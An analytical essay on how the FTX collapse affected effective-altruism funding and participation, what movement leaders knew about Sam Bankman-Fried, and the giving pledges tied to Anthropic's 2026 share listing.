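Funding trouble began before FTX failed and had a separate cause, the sharp fall in technology shares in 2022. Moskovitz's fortune came largely from Facebook, by then called Meta. In July Open Philanthropy (2022), the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, reported that its available assets had shrunk by about 40% since the end of 2021. It had tentatively planned to give $500 million that year to the global health charities GiveWell recommended. It gave $350 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, which was $150 million less than planned but more than the $300 million it gave in 2021. GiveWell (2022) also expected less from its other donors because of the fall in the stock market.

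A fall in the market hurts the charities GiveWell recommends more than most. Open Philanthropy requires each grant to promise a minimum amount of good per dollar, and it raises that bar when money is short. GiveWell's least cost-effective recommendations tend to be close to the bar, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our planned allocation to GiveWell’s recommendations*, so raising it slightly rules out a lot of spending.

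FTX's collapse mainly hurt work on long-term risks. By the end of 2022, about 30% of all the money Open Philanthropy had ever allocated had gone to that field. Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, so if that share held, the field got about $200 million from it that year. The Future Fund committed about $160 million on top of that. For a few months, this young field had nearly twice its usual funding, but it lost the increase in November.

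Open Philanthropy responded that month by pausing most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the movement. It honoured the grants it had already promised. Organisations that FTX had left without funding could apply, but Open Philanthropy offered only to evaluate them alongside other applicants.

The pause lasted until around the end of the year, while the staff worked out a new bar for funding. Holden Karnofsky describes the method in Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023). The staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months to "longtermist" work, the movement's word for work aimed at humanity's long-run future, along with some that FTX's funders had made. They did this by asking which of any two grants they would keep if they could make only one. They also estimated how much they could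 spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% return after inflation, they could spend between about 5.5% and 8% of the starting sum annually. They then divided the ranked list into tiers and decided, with a good deal of intuition, how far down the list they could afford to fund.

About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months of the boom would have cleared its new bar outright, and another 30% would have cleared it under certain conditions. Karnofsky's best single guess was that 55% would have qualified, though he stressed that the grants that fell short had not been bad. The collapse of FTX was only part of the reason for the higher bar. Karnofsky also cited the fall in Meta's shares and the growing number of good projects to choose from, without saying how much each had contributed.

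Even so, he expected the total to hold steady or rise, and it did. The table gives rough yearly sums in millions of dollars, mostly from *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. The GiveWell column excludes money from Coefficient Giving. Founders Pledge is a charity that raises money from entrepreneurs.

| Year | Coefficient Giving | GiveWell | Founders Pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 400 | 200 | no figure |
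| 2022 | 650 | 200 | 25 |
| 2023 | 650 | 200 | 80 |
| 2024 | 650 | 200 | 140 |
| 2025 | 1,000 | 490 | 180 |

These three funders' combined giving never fell from one year to the next. If the Future Fund's $160 million is added to the 2022 total, giving falls by about a tenth in 2023, from $1,035 million to $930 million, and passes its 2022 level in 2025. The real drop was smaller, because the Future Fund never paid some of what it had promised. The larger loss was in expected funding, since the fund had talked of giving several times as much.

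Other tallies look worse. The first version of *Historical EA funding data* (2025) showed grants declining steadily since 2022, but its author withdrew that conclusion after readers supplied missing figures. In the original inflation-adjusted figures, global health received 9% less in 2024 than in 2022, longtermist work 13% less and animal welfare 23% less. Those figures omit many grants that Open Philanthropy had not published. They also omit the Future Fund, whose inclusion would make the longtermist fall steeper. Funding for most causes probably fell modestly in real terms between 2022 and 2024.

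By 2025 about half of Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, some $500 million, went to reducing catastrophic risks, more than Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund together had offered the field in 2022. Most of the growth was in AI. A reader of the 2025 tally listed several organisations working on other catastrophic risks that had shrunk, including ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a disaster such as a nuclear war, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed, though lack of money was not the stated reason.

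Groups that promote the movement itself lost some support too. Fundraisers for CEA and its sister projects said in 2023 that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious, a few others were giving more to fill the gap, and most had not changed. Effective Altruism UK, a small charity, took in £114,370 in the year to March 2022 and £252,550 the year after, according to the Charity Commission's *Effective Altruism UK* entry. Its income then dropped to about £141,000 and stayed near there. The register doesn't include reasons for these changes, but the charity seems to have had a temporary boom before its income settled a little above its earlier level.

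### The vultures and the people who quit their jobs

Some members disliked the boom at the time. In April 2022 a user called CitizenTen published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum titled "The Vultures Are Circling". It described people boasting online that they had got grants by pretending to care about a cause, and chat groups formed to game the application process. One example was the Atlas Fellowship, which offered $50,000 scholarships with no strings attached. CitizenTen thought a prize bigger than most adults' yearly income would tempt almost anyone to cheat.

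Most of this was hearsay and included no count of false applications, but the argument about incentives is still a good one. A grantmaker can take applicants at their word when the sums are too small to be worth lying for. As the sums grow, so does the incentive to lie, and a heartfelt application becomes weaker evidence of sincerity. The Future Fund let outsiders recommend people they knew, which offered some protection against dishonest strangers but less against dishonest friends of the recommenders.

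Open Philanthropy was also increasing its grants quickly, so FTX was not the only source of the easy money. Some of the behaviour outlasted the boom. Early in 2024, the blogger Ozy complained that parts of the movement were still too fond of travel, adventure and famous company, when every dollar could go towards saving someone's life. In late 2025, with Anthropic's stock market listing in prospect, another member wrote that the bankruptcy had cut short the 2022 discussion, when the movement had barely begun to ask what abundant money does to a community that relies on trust.

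The people who took the boom at face value probably suffered more than anyone who exploited it. Many left their jobs, including jobs they had taken in order to earn to give, to start organisations working on AI safety. A few months later the money was gone. One forum commenter guessed in 2026 that perhaps hundreds of people had made costly career moves that looked sensible in 2022 but regrettable once FTX's money was gone, though there seems to be no proper count. Other members had planned around the 80,000 Hours estimate of $46 billion in committed funds, almost none of which had been donated yet.

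These moves could both reduce donations and increase demand for grants. If an engineer who gives away $50,000 a year quits to do safety research on a $100,000 grant, the field loses $50,000 a year in donations and has to find another $100,000. A few hundred such moves, combined with the loss of the Future Fund, would produce the crowd of good applicants that Karnofsky gave as one reason for raising the bar.

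### Two bad years and a recovery

The movement stopped growing at about the time FTX failed. CEA's newsletter had gained around 290 subscribers a month since mid-2020, but from December 2022 it lost around 150 a month. In 2023, new pledges to Giving What We Can ran about 70% below the previous year's rate. EA Funds, through which people give to grantmakers in the movement, had grown its monthly donor numbers year over year since it opened in 2017. That growth ended in December 2022, and by September 2023 it had about 20% fewer donors than a year before.

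The FTX collapse was not the only cause of the decline. William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022 with a huge publicity campaign, so later years look worse by comparison. Outreach also had less money afterwards, and figures from 80,000 Hours showed no big effect from the collapse. But weak publicity would explain a newsletter growing slowly better than it would explain one shrinking.

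The decline continued through 2024. While CEA was looking for a new chief executive, its board was open to changing direction. Zachary Robinson got the job, and in *Stewardship*, Robinson and Howie (2025) committed to running CEA as one organisation instead of winding it down.

The trend reversed in 2025. CEA reports that the number of people using its programmes grew by 20–25% at every level of involvement, against a target of 7.5–10%. Attendance at its main conferences rose from 2,294 to 2,943, and its newsletter had nearly 64,000 subscribers by early 2026. CEA's running costs rose by only 0.4%, excluding two operations it had newly taken on. At the broadest level of involvement, most of the growth came from visitors who read at least three pages of the movement's website, whose number rose from 31,000 to about 40,200, while the number of people logging in to the Effective Altruism Forum,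 where regular participants debate, rose by 1%.

Journalists still give a gloomier account. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes a movement that "nearly collapsed" and is still recovering. That overstates the damage to funding and participation, since the largest funder never cut its total giving and attendance is growing again, but it is closer to the truth about the movement's reputation.

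### Keeping away from the name

When Moss, Elsey and Sleegers asked members what they had changed, 31% said they had stopped using the term "EA" while still promoting its ideas and projects, and 15% said they had stopped promoting the movement for a while. Only 2.5% had stopped donating. The survey would have missed people who had left altogether, but those who remained were far more willing to stop using the term than to stop supporting the work. In the regular 2024 survey, 53% of members rated their comfort with telling others about their involvement above the midpoint of the scale.

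Anthropic's leaders also distance themselves from effective altruism in public. In 2025 Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism and did not identify with the terminology, adding that "it's a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, told the magazine that she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

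Many members found these remarks hard to reconcile with the record. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela's brother, signed the Giving What We Can pledge as a student and was the 43rd person to do so. Askell was the 67th. Daniela Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy. Robinson of CEA was then on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Critics on the forum called the remarks evasive, and one wrote that they made it harder to trust the company to be honest when more was at stake.

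Someone at Anthropic who identifies as an effective altruist gave a milder account in the same discussion. They said the company is far more influenced by the movement than almost any other large firm, though far less than an actual effective altruist organisation, and that reporters look for the most damning thing a person has said. People can also share a movement's ideas at 25 and not want its label at 40. The remarks about the label are a matter of taste, which people are entitled to, but the claim to be no expert is harder to believe.

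A technology executive might want distance from effective altruism for reasons other than FTX. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many people in the industry blamed the movement, rightly or not. Anthropic also had customers and politicians to think about, and it had little to gain from the effective altruist label.

Each person who quietly stops using the name "effective altruist" avoids a little embarrassment but worsens the name's reputation for those who keep it. The public sees fewer well-regarded effective altruists, while Sam Bankman-Fried remains visible as one. In the 2025 survey of American adults, 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried and 1–2% had heard of MacAskill, about the same share as for a name the researchers had made up.

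## What was known about Bankman-Fried, and whether it should have been enough

After the bankruptcy, many people said that the leaders of effective altruism should have seen it coming, but they meant different things. Some meant that a careful person could have foreseen the fraud. Others meant only that a young crypto company was quite likely to fail, for one reason or another. Still others thought the leaders had heard enough about Bankman-Fried to keep more distance from him, whatever they expected of FTX. There is little evidence that outsiders could have foreseen the fraud. The cases for expecting a failure and for keeping a distance are much better. The argument has dragged on partly because when people ask whether the leaders should have kept their distance, the replies keep addressing whether they could have foreseen the fraud.

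### The dispute at Alameda

Alameda was about five months old when its managers tried to remove Bankman-Fried. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (March 2023), four managers met with him in Berkeley in early April 2018, offered to buy him out, and threatened to resign if he refused. The next day he told them he was staying. The managers resigned, and so did roughly half of the 30 employees. His co-founder Tara Mac Aulay, an Australian, had to leave the country because her visa depended on the job.

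In a document they had written beforehand, the managers accused Bankman-Fried of "gross negligence", "misreporting numbers" and failing to tell investors about poor results. They wrote that the team did not trust him to meet investors alone. Naia Bouscal, a software engineer at Alameda, told TIME that nobody knew how much money the firm had and that there was no clear record of its trades. Executives also believed that he had agreed to keep 40% of the firm but had then registered himself as its only owner.

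Ben West left in the same wave after about three months, and gives a milder account in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. West thought Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never once prepared for their meetings, and recalls that Alameda made less money during those months than it would have by holding bitcoin. But Bankman-Fried let West tell recruits not to join, and paid West cash for shares that West had not been promised in any signed agreement. West is at least 80% sure that the story about the firm's ownership is more complicated than TIME implied. West agrees with Bouscal about the bookkeeping, and thinks it was possible to predict that a start-up with bad accounts would still have them once it became a large company.

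People still argue over whether the dispute at Alameda was about management or ethics. Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite* mentions $4 million that Alameda had misplaced, and some readers thought the dispute was mainly about Bankman-Fried's refusal to tell investors. One of those who resigned later checked the agenda for the meeting and found no mention of it. In another account, Bankman-Fried promised Mac Aulay not to leave a trading program running unattended, then did so anyway. The distinction matters because many successful founders are unpleasant managers, while breaking an agreement with colleagues and misleading investors are closer to what he later did at FTX.

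### Who heard about it

TIME reports that Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about Bankman-Fried in the weeks before the confrontation and in the months after it. Its sources say the warnings covered his honesty, his grab for control of the firm and his relationships with subordinates. In an email that TIME saw, someone complained that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as "rumor". Bouscal, who was with Mac Aulay in Stockholm airport during one of her calls with MacAskill, remembers him taking Bankman-Fried's side and "basically" threatening Mac Aulay.

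MacAskill did not give his own version until April 2024. In *Personal reflections on FTX* (2024), he writes that he heard about the dispute only afterwards, and that the people who had left described Bankman-Fried as reckless, bored by management and always wanting to double down. He said on Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024) that he had since contacted the person he allegedly threatened. They agreed that the conversation was heated but did not think MacAskill had meant to intimidate them, and he remembers it being about something else.

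These accounts conflict on when MacAskill heard complaints and whether they were about dishonesty or only bad management. Each has some support. TIME had four sources familiar with the conversations, and several people who had left Alameda or cut their investment told MacAskill that his summary was accurate. Different people may have complained to him about different things. In *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership has handled SBF* (2024), a critic compares the versions and points out that MacAskill has never said he heard no ethical complaints.

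Karnofsky acknowledged the warnings sooner. He said some of the people who left had told him what went wrong. He could see reasons to imagine "low-integrity behavior", he said, but nothing that put him in a position to go around denouncing Bankman-Fried. He also said some of this looks regrettable in hindsight.

The Centre for Effective Altruism's trustees also formally considered allegations of unethical business practices against Bankman-Fried and took no action, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*, published a week after the bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried sat on the centre's American board at the time. He left in 2019, as part of what MacAskill describes as a general reform of the board. Before Alameda existed, he had also given 80,000 Hours over £100,000, more than a tenth of everything it had raised by then. The trustees were therefore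 judging a colleague who had helped to fund their organisations.

### Could anyone have foreseen the fraud?

The people who raised the alarm in 2018 and 2019 told TIME that they had not warned of any particular crime or imagined anything on the scale of the FTX fraud. Prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, and by then these people had left. Even the critic who is hard on the leaders and wants an independent investigation thinks it "incredibly unlikely" that any of them knew of the fraud or should have expected it.

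Some of the 2018 complaints look damning now. One commenter on MacAskill's post argued that lying to investors is close to proof of fraud, and that Alameda's habit of keeping all its money in one pool is a classic sign of fraud. Another replied that Alameda traded with its own capital, so it had nothing to keep separate. That was true in 2018, but the habit became disastrous later, when FTX's customers were sending their money to the same accounts.

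By 2022 most of those who had left Alameda seem to have changed their minds about Bankman-Fried. They had expected the firm to go under, but it had made billions. Some of his former critics advised the Future Fund, took its grants or helped to hand them out, and some traded on FTX. One wrote in a private document that he had "conceded epistemic defeat". A reader objected that this proves little, because people had a financial reason to stay friendly with FTX. That is a fair point about the grants, but it does not explain why one former colleague kept most of his life savings on the exchange. He would hardly have done so if he had suspected Bankman-Fried of stealing deposits.

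The best defence of the movement's leaders is that investors with far more access also saw nothing. Sequoia and BlackRock put money into FTX. Michael Lewis spent months following Bankman-Fried and noticed no change in anyone's behaviour. But investors may not have been looking very hard for fraud. MacAskill credits Jeff Kaufman with the point that a venture capitalist loses the same amount whether a company goes to zero through theft or bad luck, so it has little reason to spend money on telling them apart. A charity has a much stronger reason, since a donor's theft can lead to clawbacks and ruin the charity's reputation. FTX's audit was also less reassuring than it seemed, because FTX had not asked the auditors to examine its internal controls.

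There was one late warning about an actual crime. According to a New Yorker report that the 2024 critic quotes, in July 2022 someone told a private Slack group of the movement's leaders that a person in government was investigating Bankman-Fried, and called his reputation "a major PR vulnerability". A member of the group recalled that the message drew little response beyond thanks. MacAskill says he does not remember seeing it. An investigation of a crypto founder could have concerned many things other than stolen deposits, so the message would not have told anyone what was wrong, but it was a good reason to ask.

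MacAskill did ask once whether anything was wrong at FTX. On a visit to the Bahamas in September 2022, he learned from Lewis that the company was trying to raise money in the Middle East, which struck him as odd. He asked Nishad Singh, the head of engineering, who said no and later pleaded guilty to fraud.

### Idealists as character witnesses

In 2022, many people thought Bankman-Fried could not be faking his altruism. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, then 21, gave the clearest version of the argument while predicting that the effective altruism movement would produce many more billionaires. He reasoned that talented people at FTX worked sixty hours a week because its profits would go to charity, and that they would not do that for someone whose commitment was in any doubt. He added that faking it would gain Bankman-Fried nothing, because he would still have to give the money away.

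Talented idealists did work very hard for FTX. Patel took the figure for their hours from an interview with Bankman-Fried, but nobody seriously disputes it. However, Patel counted only the idealists who stayed. Nearly all of Alameda's first employees were effective altruists who had joined to fund charities, according to Bouscal, and about half of the staff quit in April 2018. If the employees' hard work is evidence about Bankman-Fried's character, these departures are too.

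The argument also depends on the staff having been in a position to know about the fraud, and they were not. Halperin (2023), a lawyer who later investigated the matter, notes that the three executives who pleaded guilty testified at trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew of it. Other employees close to the inner circle kept large sums on the exchange. They saw that their boss worked all the time and talked about charity, but they could not see what Alameda owed, so their trust, though sincere, was almost no evidence about the accounts.

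It was also wrong to think that Bankman-Fried had nothing to gain by faking a commitment to charity. He could promise to give money away later without spending any at the time, and the promise attracted capital as well as the loyal staff that Patel admired. TIME's sources say that Alameda could never have raised its first money on such good terms without donors from the movement. The gifts he had already made were weaker evidence of sincerity than they looked, since prosecutors later said that customers' money paid for some of them.

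Patel may still have been right that Bankman-Fried was sincere. MacAskill thinks that if Bankman-Fried did not believe in effective altruism, it was "the most wild long con ever", because he was committed to the ideas before the movement had a name. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed MacAskill for Clearer Thinking and had spoken to many people who knew Bankman-Fried, also thinks the belief was real. The mistake was to assume that a man who is sincere about giving away his fortune will be honest about how he makes it. Patel never stated this assumption, but anyone planning to spend the money had to accept it.

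Shared ideals are weak evidence of honesty if the four people who committed the fraud held the same ideals as their innocent colleagues. MacAskill writes that everything he has heard about the character of Singh, one of the four, describes someone kind, thoughtful and honest.

Shared ideals can make matters worse by taking the place of supervision. Patel quoted Caroline Ellison's advice to give people decision-making power according to how "aligned" they were, whether through effective altruism or something else. A company that picks its senior people this way will have fewer who are inclined to object. FTX had no working board, risk department or chief financial officer, and MacAskill now thinks that knowing this would have helped far more than pooling everyone's opinion of Bankman-Fried.

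One theory is that Bankman-Fried calculated that fraud would do the most good. He once said in an interview that he would bet the whole world on slightly favourable odds. MacAskill worried about this theory but now mostly rejects it. The fraud was a terrible bet by any measure, and Eugene Soltes, a Harvard professor who studied white-collar criminals, found that they rarely weigh up their crimes so carefully. More often they drift into crime with nobody around to tell them to stop. MacAskill still suspects that indifference to downside risk, or a feeling that good deeds had earned some leeway, played a part.

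### The failure that people could have planned for

There was reason to expect FTX to fail whatever one thought of Bankman-Fried's character. In its 2021 estimate, 80,000 Hours had already warned that FTX's value could fall by 80%. A commenter on *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) wrote that massive fraud was a strange thing to happen, but that start-ups that grow quickly and lose money often go under, so a collapse of some kind was "decidedly predictable". The movement had relied too heavily on FTX's money.

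On Metaculus, a website that scores its users on the accuracy of their forecasts, about forty people had estimated the chance that FTX would default on any customer funds during 2022. In March their combined estimate was 1.3%. A member of the movement who had heard worrying things about FTX privately put the yearly risk of customers losing money at 10% in November 2021, and lowered it to 5% the following March. This person was thinking of hacks and bad investments, not fraud, and later lost some savings in the bankruptcy.

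Those annual risks add up, and the movement was planning for years ahead. If the risk stays the same each year, 1.3% a year comes to about 6% over five years, 5% to 23% and 10% to 41%. The risk to grants was higher, because FTX could have repaid every customer and still had nothing left to give away.

Few charities planned for the possibility that FTX's money would not arrive. Zachary Robinson, who became chief executive of Effective Ventures' American arm after the collapse, admits in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024) that some of the charity's projects spent money in 2022 that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. In effect, they were spending the charity's general funds. Effective Ventures had no clear procedure for a project that ran out of money, even though its combined budget exceeded $100 million.

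Defenders of the movement call much of this criticism hindsight bias. One asked the critics to list everything that had a 1% chance of going badly wrong and name the people they would have taken off other work to examine each item. This is a strong reply to the claim that someone should have investigated FTX for fraud. Fraud at FTX stands out now only because it happened, and before November 2022 it was one worry among dozens.

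This reply is much weaker as a defence of the charities that had no reserves. A crash, a hack, a fraud or a change of heart would all have left the same gap in their budgets, so one plan would have covered them all without anyone having to guess the cause. Singling out this donor as a risk doesn't take hindsight either, because two sources of wealth made up some 85% of the money supposedly committed to the movement.

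Other members answered that the movement had never thought to ask how likely trouble at FTX was, rather than having misjudged the probability. This is nearly right, since the Metaculus forecast existed but nobody seems to have had a job that required using it. A director who hires staff because a donor has promised two years of funding is assuming that the donor will stay solvent that long, and has probably never written down how likely that is.

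Asking might not have changed much, though. A planner who found the 1.3% figure would have felt reassured. The higher figures came from a member of the movement who had private doubts about reckless spending at FTX. The member shared them with a particular person in the movement, and later found that this person had forgotten most of them. The member wrote that several people had parts of the relevant information but did not put them together.

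### Reasons to keep a distance

Declining to vouch for someone takes very little evidence compared with accusing him of a crime. By 2019 several leaders knew that half of Alameda's first staff had left in anger, and if TIME is right, they also knew that some of those people called Bankman-Fried a liar. Yet in 2022, when Elon Musk was buying Twitter and texted MacAskill to ask whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill replied "Very much so!" He said in an interview that he was "remarkably aligned with Sam". He also held up Bankman-Fried on podcasts as an example of earning to give, and praised him in print for driving a Corolla.

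MacAskill says he believed Bankman-Fried, who had told him many times that he would give away 99% of his wealth and who seemed to live simply, apart from a penthouse he shared with nine other people. MacAskill thought the old complaints about Bankman-Fried had turned out to be wrong or that he had matured, since the company people had expected to collapse had become enormous.

The weakest step in the leaders' defence is treating Alameda's success as a reason to discount the earlier accusations. A colleague who said in 2018 that Bankman-Fried misreported numbers and would run the firm into the ground was making both an observation and a forecast. Alameda's billions showed that the forecast was wrong, but they had no bearing on whether he had misreported the numbers. If anything, they meant that he could do more harm by doing it again. Several of the accusers made the same mistake about their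 own testimony, which makes the leaders' mistake easier to forgive, though it was still a mistake.

Bankman-Fried wanted everything called the FTX Foundation, but MacAskill pushed for the Future Fund to have its own name because he thought it unwise to tie a charity to any company, especially a crypto company. He also opposed a media project that Bankman-Fried was keen on. The member with the private forecasts had also argued for dropping FTX from the name, and for having no further ties to Bankman-Fried. But a separate name did little good while MacAskill was both an adviser to the fund and the movement's best-known advocate.

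Charities could have kept their distance from Bankman-Fried and still taken his money. One view on the forum is that a charity should accept a gift for malaria nets from almost anyone, but should not praise the donor in return. On that view, the mistake in 2022 was letting a donor become one of the faces of the movement. A charity might still have to return the gift, as Effective Ventures did, but its reputation would suffer less.

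No one was responsible for deciding any of this. The Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team was short of staff and dealt mainly with interpersonal problems. Open Philanthropy apparently did not think that checking on another funder was its job, and the Future Fund's staff worked for Bankman-Fried. A commenter on the 2024 critic's post doubted that any group outside FTX would have taken responsibility for even $60,000 worth of vetting, though Effective Ventures later repaid more than 400 times that amount.

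Ben Delo, another crypto billionaire who gave to the movement, had already run into legal trouble, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had written about its checks on donors in February 2021. Members have since asked whether anyone applied such checks to FTX as carefully as the size of its gifts warranted. Robinson says there was a policy, but he is unsure how much effort went into it.

### The investigation by Effective Ventures

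Soon after the collapse, Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX and Alameda. Halperin, who had been a federal prosecutor for eleven years in the office that charged Bankman-Fried, led the investigation. His team interviewed dozens of people and read tens of thousands of messages and documents. They finished in September 2023 and found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures, including its trustees and the leaders of its projects, had known about the fraud.

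In December 2023, Effective Ventures published that finding and almost nothing else from the investigation. It explained in *EV updates* that more detail could expose people who had spoken in confidence and give up legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers secret. According to Robinson, the investigation was meant to prepare for a possible lawsuit, show the British regulator that the charity was dealing with the problem, and find out whether anyone needed to lose their position. Legal fees for the investigation and related work came to more than $750,000.

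Rebecca Kagan had resigned from the board over how it and other leaders handled FTX. In *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV*, she calls the investigation narrow and writes that it mainly concerned the charity's legal exposure. She wants an outside inquiry with public results, and believes that some leaders ignored warning signs about Bankman-Fried, promoted him as a good person and then showed no interest in reform. The 2024 critic agrees and lists open questions, such as who read the Slack message. Hardly anyone had accused the leaders of knowing about the theft, so clearing them of it did not explain why they had trusted him.

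Robinson doubts that another inquiry would work. He argues that the people who know the most have legal and personal reasons to keep quiet, and would talk only if the findings were vague and anonymous, which would satisfy nobody. He also thinks an investigator from inside the movement would lack credibility and an outsider would struggle to convince the community. Someone who replied to Kagan's update expected the results to be boring anyway, because rumour mills are bad at detecting fraud. These are decent reasons to think a public inquiry would be hard and expensive, though the last is again about fraud. Nobody has published a plain chronology of who heard which complaint and what they did next, though doing so would need the consent of perhaps a dozen people.

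Every member of both boards has since left, for reasons that included burnout, conflicts of interest and Kagan's disagreement. Effective Ventures now checks the background of anyone likely to give more than $50,000, and it keeps a list of people whose money it will not take. Robinson concedes that these checks would probably have missed the fraud, and he thinks finding it would have required a financial audit by experts. But the charity now also gives more weight to judgements of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime, so the complaints of 2018 would have counted under the new rule.

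### What the leaders said later

Within days of FTX's collapse, MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* that he thought it more likely than not that the company's leaders had used customers' deposits to bail out Alameda. He then said little in public for about a year and a half. His own lawyers advised silence, and he writes that the law firm Mintz came close to threatening to resign when he showed it a draft of his account, because the account might influence other witnesses.

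When he did write at length, he said he had been too trusting and too quick to assume that anyone on the same side was honest. He recalled a "crazy halo effect" around Bankman-Fried. Before he began advising the Future Fund, he asked a successful crypto investor from outside the movement about Bankman-Fried, and the investor replied, "He is a god." He now assumes that effective altruists are about as likely as similar people to commit crimes, and he trusts boards and oversight more than good character. He wishes he had left the board of Effective Ventures years earlier, because his several roles prevented him from helping when the crisis came.

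The 2024 critic thinks MacAskill left out his own incentives. MacAskill advises people to look at the incentives that others face, but his own organisations had received Bankman-Fried's money and expected a great deal more. He does say that his main worry in 2021 was whether Bankman-Fried would keep his promise to give, which is what someone hoping to receive the money would worry about.

West distrusts any plan that depends on noticing warning signs and would prefer to check every large donor by default, so that nobody has to make an accusation to start a check.

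MacAskill compared effective altruists to drivers in a 30 mph zone where everyone does 35. He wrote that they used to be able to do 35 too, but should now do 30. Another member of the movement replied that most of them had been driving perfectly well, but Bankman-Fried had been doing 60, and that the people who saw it needed the courage and skill to speak up.

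## The fortunes made at AI companies by late 2026

When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, each of its seven co-founders held stock worth roughly $20 billion, more than the fortune of about $16 billion that Bankman-Fried had shortly before FTX failed. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees could expect to become millionaires. The new wealth also has a sounder basis, because Anthropic sells AI systems to outsiders, while much of Bankman-Fried's wealth was in tokens that his own companies had issued. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

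Press reports of a windfall for nonprofits have put the total at anywhere from about $80 billion to $156 billion, depending on the day's share price and whose shares the reporter counted. Nearly all of that is stock that people or the company still own and have promised to give. Donors have already given up a small part of the stock for good, and the cash that had reached food banks and shelters by early December was tiny compared with any of these totals.

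### From $4.1 billion to a listing

Investors valued Anthropic at $4.1 billion in the spring of 2023, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*. The next year, the FTX estate sold its Anthropic shares at a price that valued the company at about $17 billion. A later funding round valued it at $183 billion, and by January 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $350 billion.

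In February Anthropic let staff sell a limited number of shares to investors, which gave them cash to spend or donate nine months before the listing. In May the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. That put it ahead of its rival OpenAI, which had valued itself at $852 billion in March, as Ruwitch (2026) reported. Employees who sold in February at close to the January price got less than half of what the same shares sold for at the listing, but a fall in the share price can't reduce what they received.

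Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share, above the $70–78 that its banks had advertised. The banks then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the proceeds from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion. The company received $91.6 billion of this, plus about $26 billion from a private sale of shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic 2026). Existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million shares in the listing, for just under $2 billion. Even if the co-founders had sold all of those, they would have sold only 1.4% of their holdings. So almost all the cash went to the company, and the founders and staff still hold most of their shares, which now have a market price.

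Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on Nasdaq, closed the first day at $97.17 and ended the third at $87.64 (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). They fell as low as $73.85 later that week, then recovered to close at $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). On 3 December they reached an intraday record of $123.18 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026).

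The published valuations are based on different share counts. The $1.5 trillion figure at the listing is "fully diluted", meaning it includes every share that staff options, share awards and convertible loans could one day create. On 3 December, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, put the company's value at $1.57 trillion, with the shares at about $119. That figure includes only the 13 billion or so shares that already exist. The share price had risen by 43% since the listing, but comparing the two valuations gives a rise of only 5%. Counted in the same way as the listing figure, the company was worth about $2.1 trillion that day.

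### The founders' pledge

Dario Amodei made the Anthropic founders' pledge public in January 2026, in an essay that warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". All seven co-founders promise to give away 80% of their personal stakes. Each owns between 232 million and 244 million shares, and together they own about 1.69 billion, roughly a tenth of the company, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Eighty percent of that is 1.35 billion shares, worth $112 billion at $83 each. The true sum is slightly lower, because the count includes options that the founders must pay to exercise. Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder too, isn't one of the seven, and Anthropic has not disclosed Mann's stake.

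In the documents for its listing, Anthropic describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders have not decided when they will give, in what amounts, or to whom. The wording is weak evidence of whether they mean it, because lawyers draft such documents to protect a company from lawsuits. But a charity that hopes for some of the $112 billion has no date to plan around and no legal claim to the money.

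Founders often keep their shares because giving away the attached votes would mean losing control of the company. Anthropic's founders don't have this reason. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American markets regulator in October, describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A company belonging to the seven founders holds it. As Sataua explains, a founder keeps a say in how that share is voted for as long as they keep 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. They could give away the other 98% without losing this influence, although a separate trust elects most of the board.

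Dario Amodei has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds. He no longer owns the shares but can still vote them. They were worth about $380 million at the listing price, a little over 2% of what he has pledged. Unlike the rest of the pledge, this gift is irrevocable, though the law sets no deadline for the funds to pay it out.

### Staff gifts and the company's match

About half of Anthropic's staff pledge shares to charity through a company matching programme. Anthropic adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share a newer employee pledges.

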